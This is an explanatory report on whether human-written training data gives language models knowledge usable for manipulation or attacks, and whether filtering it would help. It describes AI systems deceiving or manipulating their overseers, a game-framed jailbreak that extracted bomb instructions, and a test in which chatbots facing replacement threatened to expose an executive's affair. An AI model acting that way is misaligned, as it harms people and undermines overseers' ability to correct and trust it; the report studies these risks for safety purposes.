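# Does human-generated data give AI systems knowledge that enables harm, and would restricting it help?

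## What the question is and how models learn from human text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models learn from examples, most of which come from people, such as web pages, books, forum arguments, scientific papers and computer code. This material is called human-generated data, a term that also covers recordings and the ratings and conversation logs people leave when they use AI systems.

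Human-generated data contains a lot of information about how people think. Sales manuals, divorce memoirs and the confessions of con artists all show what frightens or convinces people and where their judgement goes wrong. Some writers conclude that developers should restrict the training data, since a model that was never trained on text about human weaknesses could hardly help anyone exploit them. More familiar safeguards limit what a model will output after it has been trained. Judging whether restriction would work requires understanding how models learn and making a few distinctions that people tend to blur when they argue about it.

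### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that starts with data collection, in which developers gather raw text, remove duplicates and screen for harmful or private material. This step includes data filtering, which means removing or masking chosen material before a model trains on it.

Pretraining comes next and uses by far the most data. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole collection, where p is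 the probability the model assigns to xₜ, the token at position t, given the tokens before it.

Much text consists of people reacting to one another, and a model that can tell how a jealous husband in a novel will answer his wife's excuse guesses the next words better than one that can't. So training favours regularities of human behaviour for the same reason that it favours grammar, even though that formula has no term for people. How much of this a model actually learns is an empirical question.

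*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, reports 15.1 trillion training tokens for the largest model and about 22 trillion for the smaller ones. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 15 trillion tokens is about as long as a hundred million books. No team of people could read that much, so any filter has to be largely automatic.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. If asked a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers often then add a stage called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines this as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised material such as code, mathematics and worked instructions, mixed with some of the general text. A filter applied only to the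 pretraining data would miss anything added during midtraining.

Post-training makes the base model useful, with far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so human judgement matters less. A preference rating records which of two answers one person liked better. Many ratings together show what people approve of, but they contain no theory of psychology, so they would need a different filter from a textbook on behaviour.

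Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text that other AI models generate. This only partly avoids human-generated data, because those other models learned mostly from people, and what they learned about people can pass to the new model.

The last way human text reaches a model is at the time of use, after training has ended. A user types a request, pastes in a document or uploads a file. The developer may also connect the model to web search or a database, which is called retrieval. This text does not change the model's weights, but the model can use it for as long as it remains part of the input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on models that act through tools, notes that the field long concentrated on learning during training and now gives a growing role to learning when the model is queried. This trend complicates proposals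 to restrict training data, because a model can still be given text at the time of use that was excluded from its training.

Outsiders know the ingredients only in outline. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, give its stated goal as transparency, so that affected people can exercise their rights, notably over copyright and data protection. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company lists:

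- text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with pages that its own crawler collected
- data from partners and other third parties
- conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' privacy settings and opt-outs
- synthetic data from its earlier models
- material that experienced professionals created to represent real office work

The text alone comes to more than 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, describes similar data, plus physical texts the company acquired, preference data for reinforcement learning, and chats from users who sent feedback or otherwise agreed to the use. Neither company discloses how much of its text concerns psychology, persuasion or fraud. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment, criticizes Anthropic for describing its data mostly at a high level.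 Outsiders can therefore only guess what a ban on some subject would remove from a leading model.

### Three kinds of knowledge

"Knowledge that enables harm" covers at least three things.

General knowledge of how people behave covers patterns true of people at large, such as that people in a hurry check less carefully. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany wants to keep this kind of knowledge from models by banning behavioural economics and neuroscience from their training data.

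Information about a particular person might be, for example, that a retired teacher lost her husband in March and has a grandson travelling in Peru. Pretraining data may include such facts if they were on the public web, though developers try to limit this. OpenAI, for instance, describes filters that reduce the personal information in its training data. A model is more likely to get facts about a private individual during use, when someone pastes that person's social media posts into the prompt or has the system search for them.

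Dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to grow a dangerous virus in a laboratory, is about the world rather than about people. It counts as human-generated only because people wrote it down. This report includes it because developers and researchers have already tried filtering it, especially in biology, and their experience is the closest thing to a test of whether restricting human-generated data helps.

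A single crime can draw on more than one kind of knowledge. A caller who pretends to be a woman's grandson, in trouble and short of money, needs facts about the family and some understanding of how a frightened grandmother will react. Personalization, which means fitting a message to what the sender knows about its recipient, always requires both. Removing only behavioural science or only personal data from training would not affect the other kind of knowledge, so a proposal has to specify which kind it targets.

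### Misuse, and manipulation that nobody asked for

Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to do harm, as the caller above did if a chatbot wrote his script. A system might also manipulate people without being asked, to pursue a goal it was given or picked up in training. Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use and malfunctions as separate sources of risk. They also describe some manipulative effects that nobody intends, as when developers tune a companion app to keep users engaged and the app fosters dependence.

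The difference between misuse and unprompted manipulation matters for the case for restriction. A fraudster has his own aim and usually knows something about tricking people already, so the model's knowledge of psychology matters only for what it adds to his. A system that manipulates people unasked has only its own knowledge of human weakness to work with, so removing that knowledge looks more useful. Misuse is the main subject here, but some arguments for restriction started from the worry about unprompted manipulation. Skladany moves between the two, and his point about scheming chatbots does not by itself show that filtering would hinder a fraudster.

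### Persuasion and manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion does this with facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting the facts. They treat deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion falls outside the definition because it removes options by force.

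King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, gives the example of two AI models that advise a patient on a medical decision. One supplies facts that help the patient choose well, while the other uses fear to push the patient into a harmful choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists more everyday ways one person might get another to do what he wants, including guilt trips, peer pressure, and dwelling on what the other person fears about the alternative.

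Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), from which Akbulut and colleagues take their framework, acknowledges that many real exchanges contain both. Its example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise. If the coach also shames the client for missing a session, the same conversation includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Manipulation can also work through a person's reasoning. A politician who quotes scripture he doesn't believe, so that devout voters will think he shares their faith, relies on them to draw an inference. This counts as manipulation only because the definition includes a clause on misrepresentation.

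The same knowledge can serve both helpful and harmful purposes, so filtering it out of training data removes it for both. For example, a doctor who wants a nervous patient to accept a vaccine and a quack who wants the same patient to refuse it both benefit from knowing what the patient fears.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm occurs even when the manipulation fails, because it disrespects the person's reasoning, while outcome harm requires that the person changes their beliefs or behaviour in a way that hurts them. The EU's AI Act is based mainly on outcomes, and bans manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Outcomes also seem the better measure in a debate about misuse, because people fear losing their savings to a fraudster.

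### Knowledge and propensity

A model's knowledge is what it can state or use, and its propensity is how it tends to behave. A model may be able to describe many ways to make someone feel guilty and never try one. Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity as the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages, both when it is instructed to manipulate and when it is given only a hidden goal to pursue. They distinguish this from efficacy, which is whether people's beliefs or behaviour change.

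Developers can work on either a model's knowledge or its propensity to help with harm. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its propensity but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so a user who gets around the refusal can still use what the model learned. Filtering the training data aims to keep the knowledge out of the model, so that users cannot extract it. But a model that lacks this knowledge may still comply with a request to help with a fraud, using whatever else it has learned.

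### The argument for restriction in five premises

Put together, the case for keeping data out of training needs five claims:

1. **The knowledge comes from human-generated data.** Evidence that models reach the same knowledge by another route, for instance by trial and error in simulated settings, would count against this.
2. **The knowledge contributes materially to harm.** It would count against this if people did as much damage with a model that lacked the knowledge, because the harm depends on something else, such as cheap fluent writing or stolen personal details.
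3. **Leaving the data out leaves the model without the knowledge.** A filtered model that did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of the knowledge, having pieced it together from the remaining text, would count against this.
4. **The knowledge cannot be cheaply regained.** It would count against this if a short round of further training, a document in the prompt or a web search gave the model back what the filter took away.
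5. **What is lost is worth less than the harm prevented.** Evidence that filtered models do markedly worse at work people value, such as teaching or counselling or warning people about scams, while misuse falls only a little, would count against this.

The argument needs all five, but none has to hold absolutely. A filter that left gaps in a model's knowledge of some subject might still stop casual users, even if a determined user could fill those gaps for a few thousand dollars. How much that helps depends on who does most of the harm and on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further on whatever they like, whereas a company that serves a model over the internet can refuse to train it on certain material or block certain searches.

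Which premises hold can also depend on the kind of knowledge. Removing a few thousand documents from the training data might keep a laboratory protocol out of a model, but the protocol might be of little use to someone without a laboratory anyway. The knowledge that people dislike losing money would be harder to remove, because it appears in almost every newspaper. Results from biology therefore bear on the third and fourth claims for technical knowledge, but applying them to psychology requires a further argument.

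## The argument for building AI that knows little about people

Years before ChatGPT, some AI safety researchers argued that an AI system might be safer if it knew less about people. They worried mostly about systems that would mislead their own makers. Writers concerned with crime and propaganda later made similar proposals, but only part of the earlier reasoning applies to these proposals.

### Auditing a system that knows its judges

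*Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay from early 2019 by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes the case for building AI that knows little about people. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of very capable AI. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. They use "human model" for anything such a system learns about what people want, approve of or do, including imitations of how people think.

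In their view, a human model mostly captures what people approve of. People don't fully know what they would want on reflection, so a system has to learn from substitutes, such as whether someone approves a proposal after reading it for a few minutes. A system that becomes very good at getting approval may stop giving people what they wanted. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimizes for it.

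Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a city that wants an AI system to design its mass transit. The engineers don't fully trust the system, so they first run it in isolation on data from invented cities, including some very odd ones. The designs look sensible and come with figures and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think the engineers should trust these designs more if the system has no human model. A system that knows about tunnels and timetables but nothing about engineers can hardly tailor its work to their tastes, so a design that impresses them probably has real merits. If the system also knows what impresses engineers, it might have relied on that knowledge rather than on the design's merits. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which is a worse measure of a student's knowledge if she studied old exam papers instead of the material.

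They give no figures, but some invented ones show how much this could matter. Suppose the system produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good. The engineers approve 90% of the good designs and mistakenly approve 10% of the bad ones. That makes 90 good designs and 90 bad ones, so an approved design is good half the time:

P(good | approved) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Now suppose the system uses knowledge of the engineers to make its bad designs look good, so that 60% of them pass. The engineers approve the same 90 good designs along with 540 bad ones, and the chance that an approved design is good falls to 90 in 630, or about 14%. The engineers are as careful as before, but their approval is now much weaker evidence that a design is good.

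This calculation is biased against human models because it assumes that knowing about people doesn't improve the designs. A system that knows how far commuters will walk in the rain should lay out better routes. If such knowledge raised the share of good designs from 10% to 40%, about half of the approved designs would again be good, even if 60% of the bad ones passed. So the argument depends on whether knowledge of people improves the designs more than it improves their presentation. Kumar and Garrabrant expect it to improve presentation more, because human judgement decides which designs pass and nobody has an independent measure of quality. That seems plausible for a transit system, whose faults may take years to show, but less so for a computer program that either runs or crashes.

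Knowledge of the judges isn't enough by itself, either, because the system also needs a propensity to use it to win approval. Most of the training methods Kumar and Garrabrant have in mind create that propensity, because they reward what people approve of.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that a system without a human model wouldn't avoid the problem entirely. Engineers who reject or rework designs until they see no more flaws may end up with a system whose flaws they can't see. They consider this pressure weaker, since it acts only between versions of the system, not throughout training.

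### Bugs, and the step from modelling to manipulating

The essay's other main argument is that the people who build the first AGI might make programming mistakes, even if they have a sound theory of safe AI. Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that the faulty system knew little about human preferences. Their toy example is a sign error that makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective. A system meant to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, but the result could be terrible if the system was meant to satisfy people's deepest preferences. An accurate record of those preferences would also give outsiders something to threaten if they wanted to extort concessions from the system.

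Knowledge of people could also help a system manipulate them. A system that wanted to hide its activities or break into a secure computer would find it easier with a good psychological model of its overseers, because it could work out what mistakes they make and which loopholes they overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," meaning that a small error could turn a system that understands people into one that uses its understanding against them.

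Kumar and Garrabrant discuss two further worries more briefly. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed beings might come to contain one. They think modelling humans adds only a little to the second risk.

All of this concerns accidents, but an AI system that helps a fraudster write a convincing lie is doing what he asked. The claim that a model of human psychology makes manipulation easier does apply to him, but Kumar and Garrabrant support it only by reasoning about a system that has to get past its overseers without human help. They don't consider how much such a model would add to what an experienced fraudster already knows.

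### What Kumar and Garrabrant concede

They list several reasons why avoiding human models is hard. One is that a system without them may be of little use. Even if it could prove theorems or assemble materials atom by atom, someone would still have to turn "make the future better" into tasks that refer to nothing human, and no one knows how to do that in general. Exact written instructions tend to leave out things people care about, which is one reason researchers moved towards systems that infer what people mean.

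Tasks that seem unrelated to people also contain information about them. A transit system exists to carry people, so a full description of a transit problem includes facts about them. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. This is a problem for any filter, because an AI system can learn the excluded knowledge from the tasks it is given.

A system without models of people might also perform worse. People are good at some kinds of thinking that developers want to automate, and copying how people do it may be the best method available. The copy would then carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

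For these reasons Kumar and Garrabrant call for more practical research on safety methods that don't need a human model, rather than a ban. Such methods include ways to contain a system or limit its side effects. Most practical safety research at the time relied on human feedback. They also think a developer should decide early whether to model people, and that a system should do it either very well or not at all. Their argument therefore doesn't support a partial restriction that leaves a model with a patchy understanding of people.

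### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

Garrabrant later changed his mind about which reason mattered most. In February 2021 he discussed the essay with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who doubted its conclusions. Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript that August as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

Garrabrant explained there that by "close" he now meant that an observer would struggle to tell modelling people from manipulating them, and no longer mainly that a system might slip from the first into the second. He guessed that after twenty years of work on seeing roughly what a system is thinking about, researchers might be able to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models its overseer to help him from one that models him to trick him. A rule against all thinking about people would therefore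 be easier to check than a rule against manipulation.

This version of the argument is stronger than the one from bugs because it doesn't depend on modelling people turning into manipulating them by accident. But it only works if the system hardly ever thinks about people. If its ordinary work requires understanding them, the observer will find thoughts about people every day and learn nothing from them.

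Shah suggested rating how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10. He argued that the rating depends mainly on the system's task and much less on where its training feedback comes from. A system trained to do physics would learn little about people even if people gave the feedback, while a system that sells things will learn a great deal about them however it is trained. In Bensinger's post, Shah therefore favours steering AI towards work like physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He thinks this steering is largely independent of technical research.

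Language models don't fit this scheme well, because predicting what people will write next is itself a task about people. A chatbot would rank high on the scale by Shah's criterion even if its users only asked it about physics.

Garrabrant answered that feedback matters more than Shah allowed. People can judge a system by its results, such as whether a bridge design holds up in a simulation, and this feedback may contain little information about the judges. They can also judge how the system reached its results, but nobody knows how to do this independently of human habits of thought, so the system picks up a lot about its judges. Shah accepted this and said he had not appreciated it before. He supposed, using a number he admitted was made up, that feedback on reasoning would increase the human information in a physics system tenfold. He thought it would add about 1% in a sales system.

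Shah argued instead that supervising how a system thinks could make it much safer. A ban on human models would rule out this supervision, one of the main ways to check a system, because the system would learn about people from being supervised. Without human guidance, the system would also have to learn to reason by a process like evolution, and might end up thinking in ways nobody can follow. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real danger, but he considered it different in kind from the danger of manipulation. He wanted researchers to work on both, since he wasn't confident in any existing plan.

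They also differed over what happens as systems become more capable. Shah mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than people would be safer if it had learned little about them, since a successful betrayal requires predicting how people will respond. He was much more afraid of a vastly smarter system. If it had goals, it would probably seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the world and the people in it, and it could learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on the approach forever.

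Neither man expected the plan to succeed. Shah thought the usual path of training with human oversight was more than a hundred times more likely to work, while Garrabrant defended the plan as a long shot worth studying. A reader asked why a company would choose such methods over whatever gives the best results soonest and cheapest. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant had left these incentives out of the discussion because they both knew about them and probably agreed on how strong they were.

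### STEM AI and simulated worlds

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a training method he calls STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that show what it is computing to make sure it models nothing outside those subjects. Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant for the reasons and expects such a model to be much less able to trick people.

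The proposal includes the inspection tools because restricting the data isn't enough on its own. Hubinger suspects that the best possible problem-solver would still develop goals that conflict with people's. Even a model that reasons only about its assigned problems could create other models that reason about more than those problems.

Hubinger thinks a model confined to science might still bring large benefits, for example by predicting how proteins fold or helping to cure diseases. But he acknowledges that it could not help researchers make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people and what they want. It might therefore speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the means of controlling it. Of the eleven approaches he reviews, this is the only one he considers unable to help with safety research.

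Another way to avoid human data is to train an agent in a simulated world. Kumar and Garrabrant briefly mention virtual environments generated by a program, and think an AI that learns in one is much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video. Garrabrant and Shah discussed a small-scale working example, programs that master the board game Go by playing against themselves. These programs need no human examples because Go has exact rules and a clear winner. Garrabrant hoped researchers could put some scientific problems into a similar form, but called this "super hard".

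A system trained in a simulated world without people could still learn about bluffing and ambush if that world contained other agents with their own goals. Garrabrant found it worrying for a system to reason about agents in general, though less so than about humans, and he didn't know whether a very capable system could avoid reasoning about agents.

The large developers train on general text instead, so a restriction would now mean removing selected material from that text. Ben Moshe and Skladany both propose this.

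### Withholding attack knowledge

In *On excluding dangerous information from training*, Ben Moshe proposes leaving out knowledge that helps people attack computers or make biological weapons. All of his detailed examples come from computer security, because he knows far more about it than about biology. He would remove records of specific security flaws, descriptions of common types of flaw, techniques for exploiting them, material on attackers' tools, and explanations of the defences that attackers have to defeat. He is less sure about removing the source code of common targets, such as the part of Linux that handles internet traffic.

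He argues that filtering is feasible because the subject is narrow. Developers could train a small language model to recognise such material and remove it automatically. The filter would not need to catch every document, because models need many examples to learn something well. He also argues that most legitimate users never need this knowledge, so removing it would barely affect the model's other abilities. Professionals who do need it, such as people companies hire to test their security, could train specialised models.

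Ben Moshe doesn't think filtering would stop every attacker. A criminal could still train his own advanced model, or get hold of an existing one and train it further, but either would take skill, money and time. He argues that a filtered model could cause harm unasked only if it found the missing knowledge on the internet or invented the attacks itself. He expected models to become able to do either only after they had become dangerous in other ways. Chatbots now commonly search the web, which weakens his argument about finding the knowledge online. Open-weight models also make it cheaper for a criminal to obtain a model and retrain it.

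A commenter objected that a model that knows nothing about security will write insecure code. People would put that code on the internet, and criminals would take over the machines that run it. This would also harm people who had never used the model. A well-behaved model might warn users that it doesn't know about security, but the commenter expected users in a hurry to ignore the warning. The commenter thought it might even be safer to train a model on no code at all, since it would then not produce bad solutions that look good.

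Ben Moshe replied that writing safe code and attacking other people's code require mostly different knowledge. Programmers should know the common mistakes, so he agreed that this material should probably stay in the training data. But they don't need to know about many of the defences, because the operating system and the compiler (the software that turns source code into a runnable program) apply them automatically. They also don't need a list of flaws found in particular products last year, which an attacker can use against anyone who hasn't yet installed the fixes.

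At least one reader said the reply had convinced them. The reply makes the proposal easier to defend but also narrower, because the original list included common types of flaw such as heap overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Offence and defence are harder to separate when the knowledge is about people. A compiler can protect a programmer who has never heard of a particular attack, but someone who answers a fraudster's call has less automatic protection and may depend on recognising the trick.

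### Skladany's ban on behavioural science

Skladany applies the same remedy to human weaknesses in an essay dated November 20, 2025 (Noema, *Martin Skladany*). He is a law professor whose subjects include intellectual property, AI and health law (Penn State Dickinson Law, *Professor Martin Skladany proposes 'Datarails' as a new AI safety measure*). He calls legal limits on what goes into a model "datarails," by analogy with the guardrails that limit what comes out.

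His ban on behavioural economics and neuroscience would cover findings that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently (framing), mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain (loss aversion), and lean toward the first number they hear (anchoring). In neuroscience, he names research on how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions.

He argues that guardrails can be bypassed, as when a hacker got bomb-making instructions out of ChatGPT by proposing a game in which its rules didn't apply. Programmers can't foresee every such trick, so he thinks it simpler to check the data beforehand. Some harmful output is also hard to recognise. A chatbot could mislead people slowly by mixing occasional falsehoods with many accurate statements, and no single answer would look bad enough to block. He expects the harm to be large because companies already exploit psychology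 for profit. Video games, for example, keep people playing with rewards at unpredictable intervals. A capable chatbot could manipulate people more subtly and also influence how they vote.

These are good reasons to want something besides guardrails, but weaker reasons for this ban. Bomb-making instructions are the kind of technical knowledge Ben Moshe wants to remove, and a filter can look for chemicals and quantities. Skladany also points out that China's censors remove discussion of Tiananmen Square, but they too look for an identifiable topic. Loss aversion is harder to spot, since a novel about a man who won't sell his falling shares may illustrate it without using any related terms.

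His opening example has a similar weakness. In a test by Anthropic, chatbots with access to an executive's emails learned that he planned to replace them, and often threatened to reveal his affair. Restricting their training data could not have hidden the affair, because they found it in the emails. To use it as a threat, they needed to know that people fear exposure, which any reader of crime novels knows.

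Skladany himself concedes that AI might work out the same weaknesses from how people communicate, without the research. He treats this as a future possibility and says it doesn't excuse developers from acting now. But current models may already get most of their knowledge of people this way, through pretraining. If so, his ban would remove the scientific account of human weaknesses but leave the examples of them in place.

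He would allow exceptions for some medical and public health uses, and for specialised educational tools that developers keep separate from other AI systems and the internet. By allowing these, he acknowledges that the banned research has good uses, but he doesn't weigh what general chatbots would lose without it. To enforce the ban, he proposes documentation, inspection of random samples of training data, and rewards for hackers who find banned knowledge in a model.

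### How the proposals stand on the five premises

None of these papers includes an experiment on a filtered model. The table shows how each one treats the five claims that the case for restriction depends on.

| Premise | Kumar and Garrabrant | Hubinger's STEM AI | Ben Moshe | Skladany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The knowledge comes from human-generated data | Assume it, with a brief contrast between human text and virtual worlds | Assumes it | Assumes it, but allows that a strong model could invent attacks | Assumes it |
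| 2. The knowledge contributes materially to harm | Argue for it, for systems that deceive their overseers | Takes it from Kumar and Garrabrant | Asserts it and cites others | Argues from games, social media and advertising |
| 3. Leaving the data out leaves the model without the knowledge | Doubt it, since tasks contain traces of people | Relies on inspection tools as well | Argues for it, because the subject is narrow | Concedes that it may fail |
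| 4. The knowledge cannot be cheaply regained | Do not defend it | Does not defend it | Argues from the cost to attackers | Does not defend it |
| 5. What is lost is worth less than the harm prevented | Leave it open | Leaves it open and describes large losses | Argues for it, then narrows the filter | Offers exceptions but no comparison |

Ben Moshe defends the most premises, but for technical knowledge, where the third and fifth are easiest to believe. Skladany needs all five to hold for knowledge of people, and his own concession about ordinary communication weakens the third. The concession doesn't affect the first premise, because ordinary communication is also human-generated data. But it means that a ban on two academic fields would leave most of the source of that knowledge unrestricted.

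The fourth premise matters more for misuse than for the dangers Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind. A system in an isolated test can use only what it learned in training and what its overseers show it, but a fraudster can paste a chapter on persuasion and his victim's last ten posts into the prompt.

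## What models learn about human behaviour from text

Since about 2022, researchers have tested how well language models predict what people believe, choose and do. The results support the first premise of the case for restriction, that models get their knowledge of people from human-generated data, but provide much less evidence about which data it comes from.

### Why predicting text rewards modelling its author

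Pretraining rewards a model for giving more probability to the words that actually come next. Those words depend partly on things the text never states, such as the writer's mood. If a stands for one possible state of the writer, the rules of probability give

p(next | text) = Σₐ p(a | text) × p(next | a, text)

The first factor is how likely the writer is to be in that state, given the text so far. The second is how likely a writer in that state is to continue in a particular way.

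Suppose a tenant is writing to a landlord who has kept her deposit, and she is equally likely to be angry or afraid. Angry tenants next write "My lawyer will be in touch" 20% of the time, and frightened tenants do so 2% of the time. A model that can't tell which she is gives the sentence a probability of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11. If she writes it, the model's loss, the quantity that pretraining lowers, is −ln 0.11 = 2.21.

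If an earlier line reads "I have kept copies of everything," which angry tenants write nine times as often as frightened ones, the chance that she is angry rises to 90% by Bayes' rule. A model that has learned this gives the lawyer sentence a probability of 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.182, and its loss falls to 1.70. A model that wrongly assigned a 90% probability to fear would have a loss of 3.27.

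The formula holds for any set of probabilities, so it doesn't prove that a model contains a separate estimate of anger. The same prediction could come from thousands of small associations between phrases. This makes little difference to whether filtering works, because in both cases the model learned from letters, and a filter aimed at books about emotion would leave the letters in.

### Predicting the results of experiments

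One way to test what a model knows about human behaviour is to ask it to predict the results of an experiment on people. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) did this for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, about the same as the pooled forecasts of 119 experts (0.87). The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was 0.07.

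Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which covered 70 survey experiments on Americans. They asked GPT-4 to answer as fictional respondents, some of whom saw the message under test, and took the difference between the two groups' answers as the predicted effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. In July 2026 *Nature* published an extended version led by Ashwini Ashokkumar. The correlation stayed high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers.

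GPT-4 was better at ranking effects than at judging their size. It overestimated them by a factor of about two, though taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* notes that human forecasters exaggerate as well. GPT-4 was also much less accurate on 15 very large studies that included field experiments. The economist Steve Bickley points out that a good ranking is enough for some kinds of misuse. Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to discourage COVID vaccination. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose among existing ones.

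*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) set newer models a harder test. It gave them the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomized trials, and asked them to forecast the size of each effect without web search. It tested each model only on studies whose results first became public after that model's training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, this left 862 effects from 21 papers. The model's median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies between people), compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers.

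On the same papers, Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1 and 0.035 for the average guess. Always predicting no effect gave an error of 0.040, which shows that most of the effects were small. Vivalt didn't ask human experts to forecast the same results, so her study can't show whether Astra is more accurate than they are. Some of Astra's accuracy came from the prompt. Forecasts were more accurate when the plan was longer, and longer plans often state what the researchers expect to find.

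Convincing simulated answers are a poor guide to whether a model can estimate the effects of an experimental treatment. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared models on a cross-national climate experiment. Models that predicted individual answers about equally well differed widely in how well they estimated the treatment's effects. Choosing the prompts that produced the most realistic answers made the estimates worse.

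None of these studies trained a model on the experiments it had to predict. Its knowledge therefore came from pretraining and ordinary post-training, plus whatever the prompt supplied. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a way to express the value of that knowledge. They ask how many real people a researcher would need to survey before a standard statistical model predicted as well as the language model. If e_N is the statistical model's error after training on N people, the "equivalent sample size" is

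N* = min{N : e_N ≤ e_LLM}

Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 short descriptions of people from an American household survey released after the model's training data ended. A statistical model needed data on at least 590 people to match GPT-4's predictions of who owned a home, at least 41 for drinking, and at least 17 for hourly wages. For smoking, the researchers couldn't rule out that data on one person would be enough. The web has plenty of text about smoking, so the amount of writing on a subject appears to be a poor guide to what a model can predict about it.

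### Centaur and training on behavioural data

Researchers can also train a model directly on records of what people did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text to create a dataset called Psych-101. They built their model, Centaur, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to predict the choices. The fine-tuning took about five days on one graphics processor and added trainable parameters equal to 0.15% of Llama's size.

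Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. They scored each model by its average loss on people's actual choices, where lower is better:

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |

The last column converts the loss back into a probability. Llama nearly matched models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and fitted to these data. Pretraining doesn't fully explain this result, because the prompt contained everything the participant had done so far, and people tend to repeat their earlier choices. Training on behavioural data produced the improvement from 0.58 to 0.44.

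Centaur also improved on Llama in experiments that Psych-101 didn't contain. In a game with three slot machines the loss fell from 0.62 to 0.42, and on logic questions from a law school test it fell from 1.92 to 1.65. A smaller version, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, did worse on unfamiliar experiments, so how well the behavioural training generalises seems to depend on what the base model had already learned.

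Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment that can be described in words, but many psychologists object. *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* (University of Bristol) describes tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Science (2025) reported that critics found it could recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* disputes its contribution to psychological theory but considers the Psych-101 dataset a valuable resource. These objections are serious if Centaur is meant to explain the mind, but they matter less to the question of harm, because someone who wants to exploit people needs to know what they will choose, however the model predicts it.

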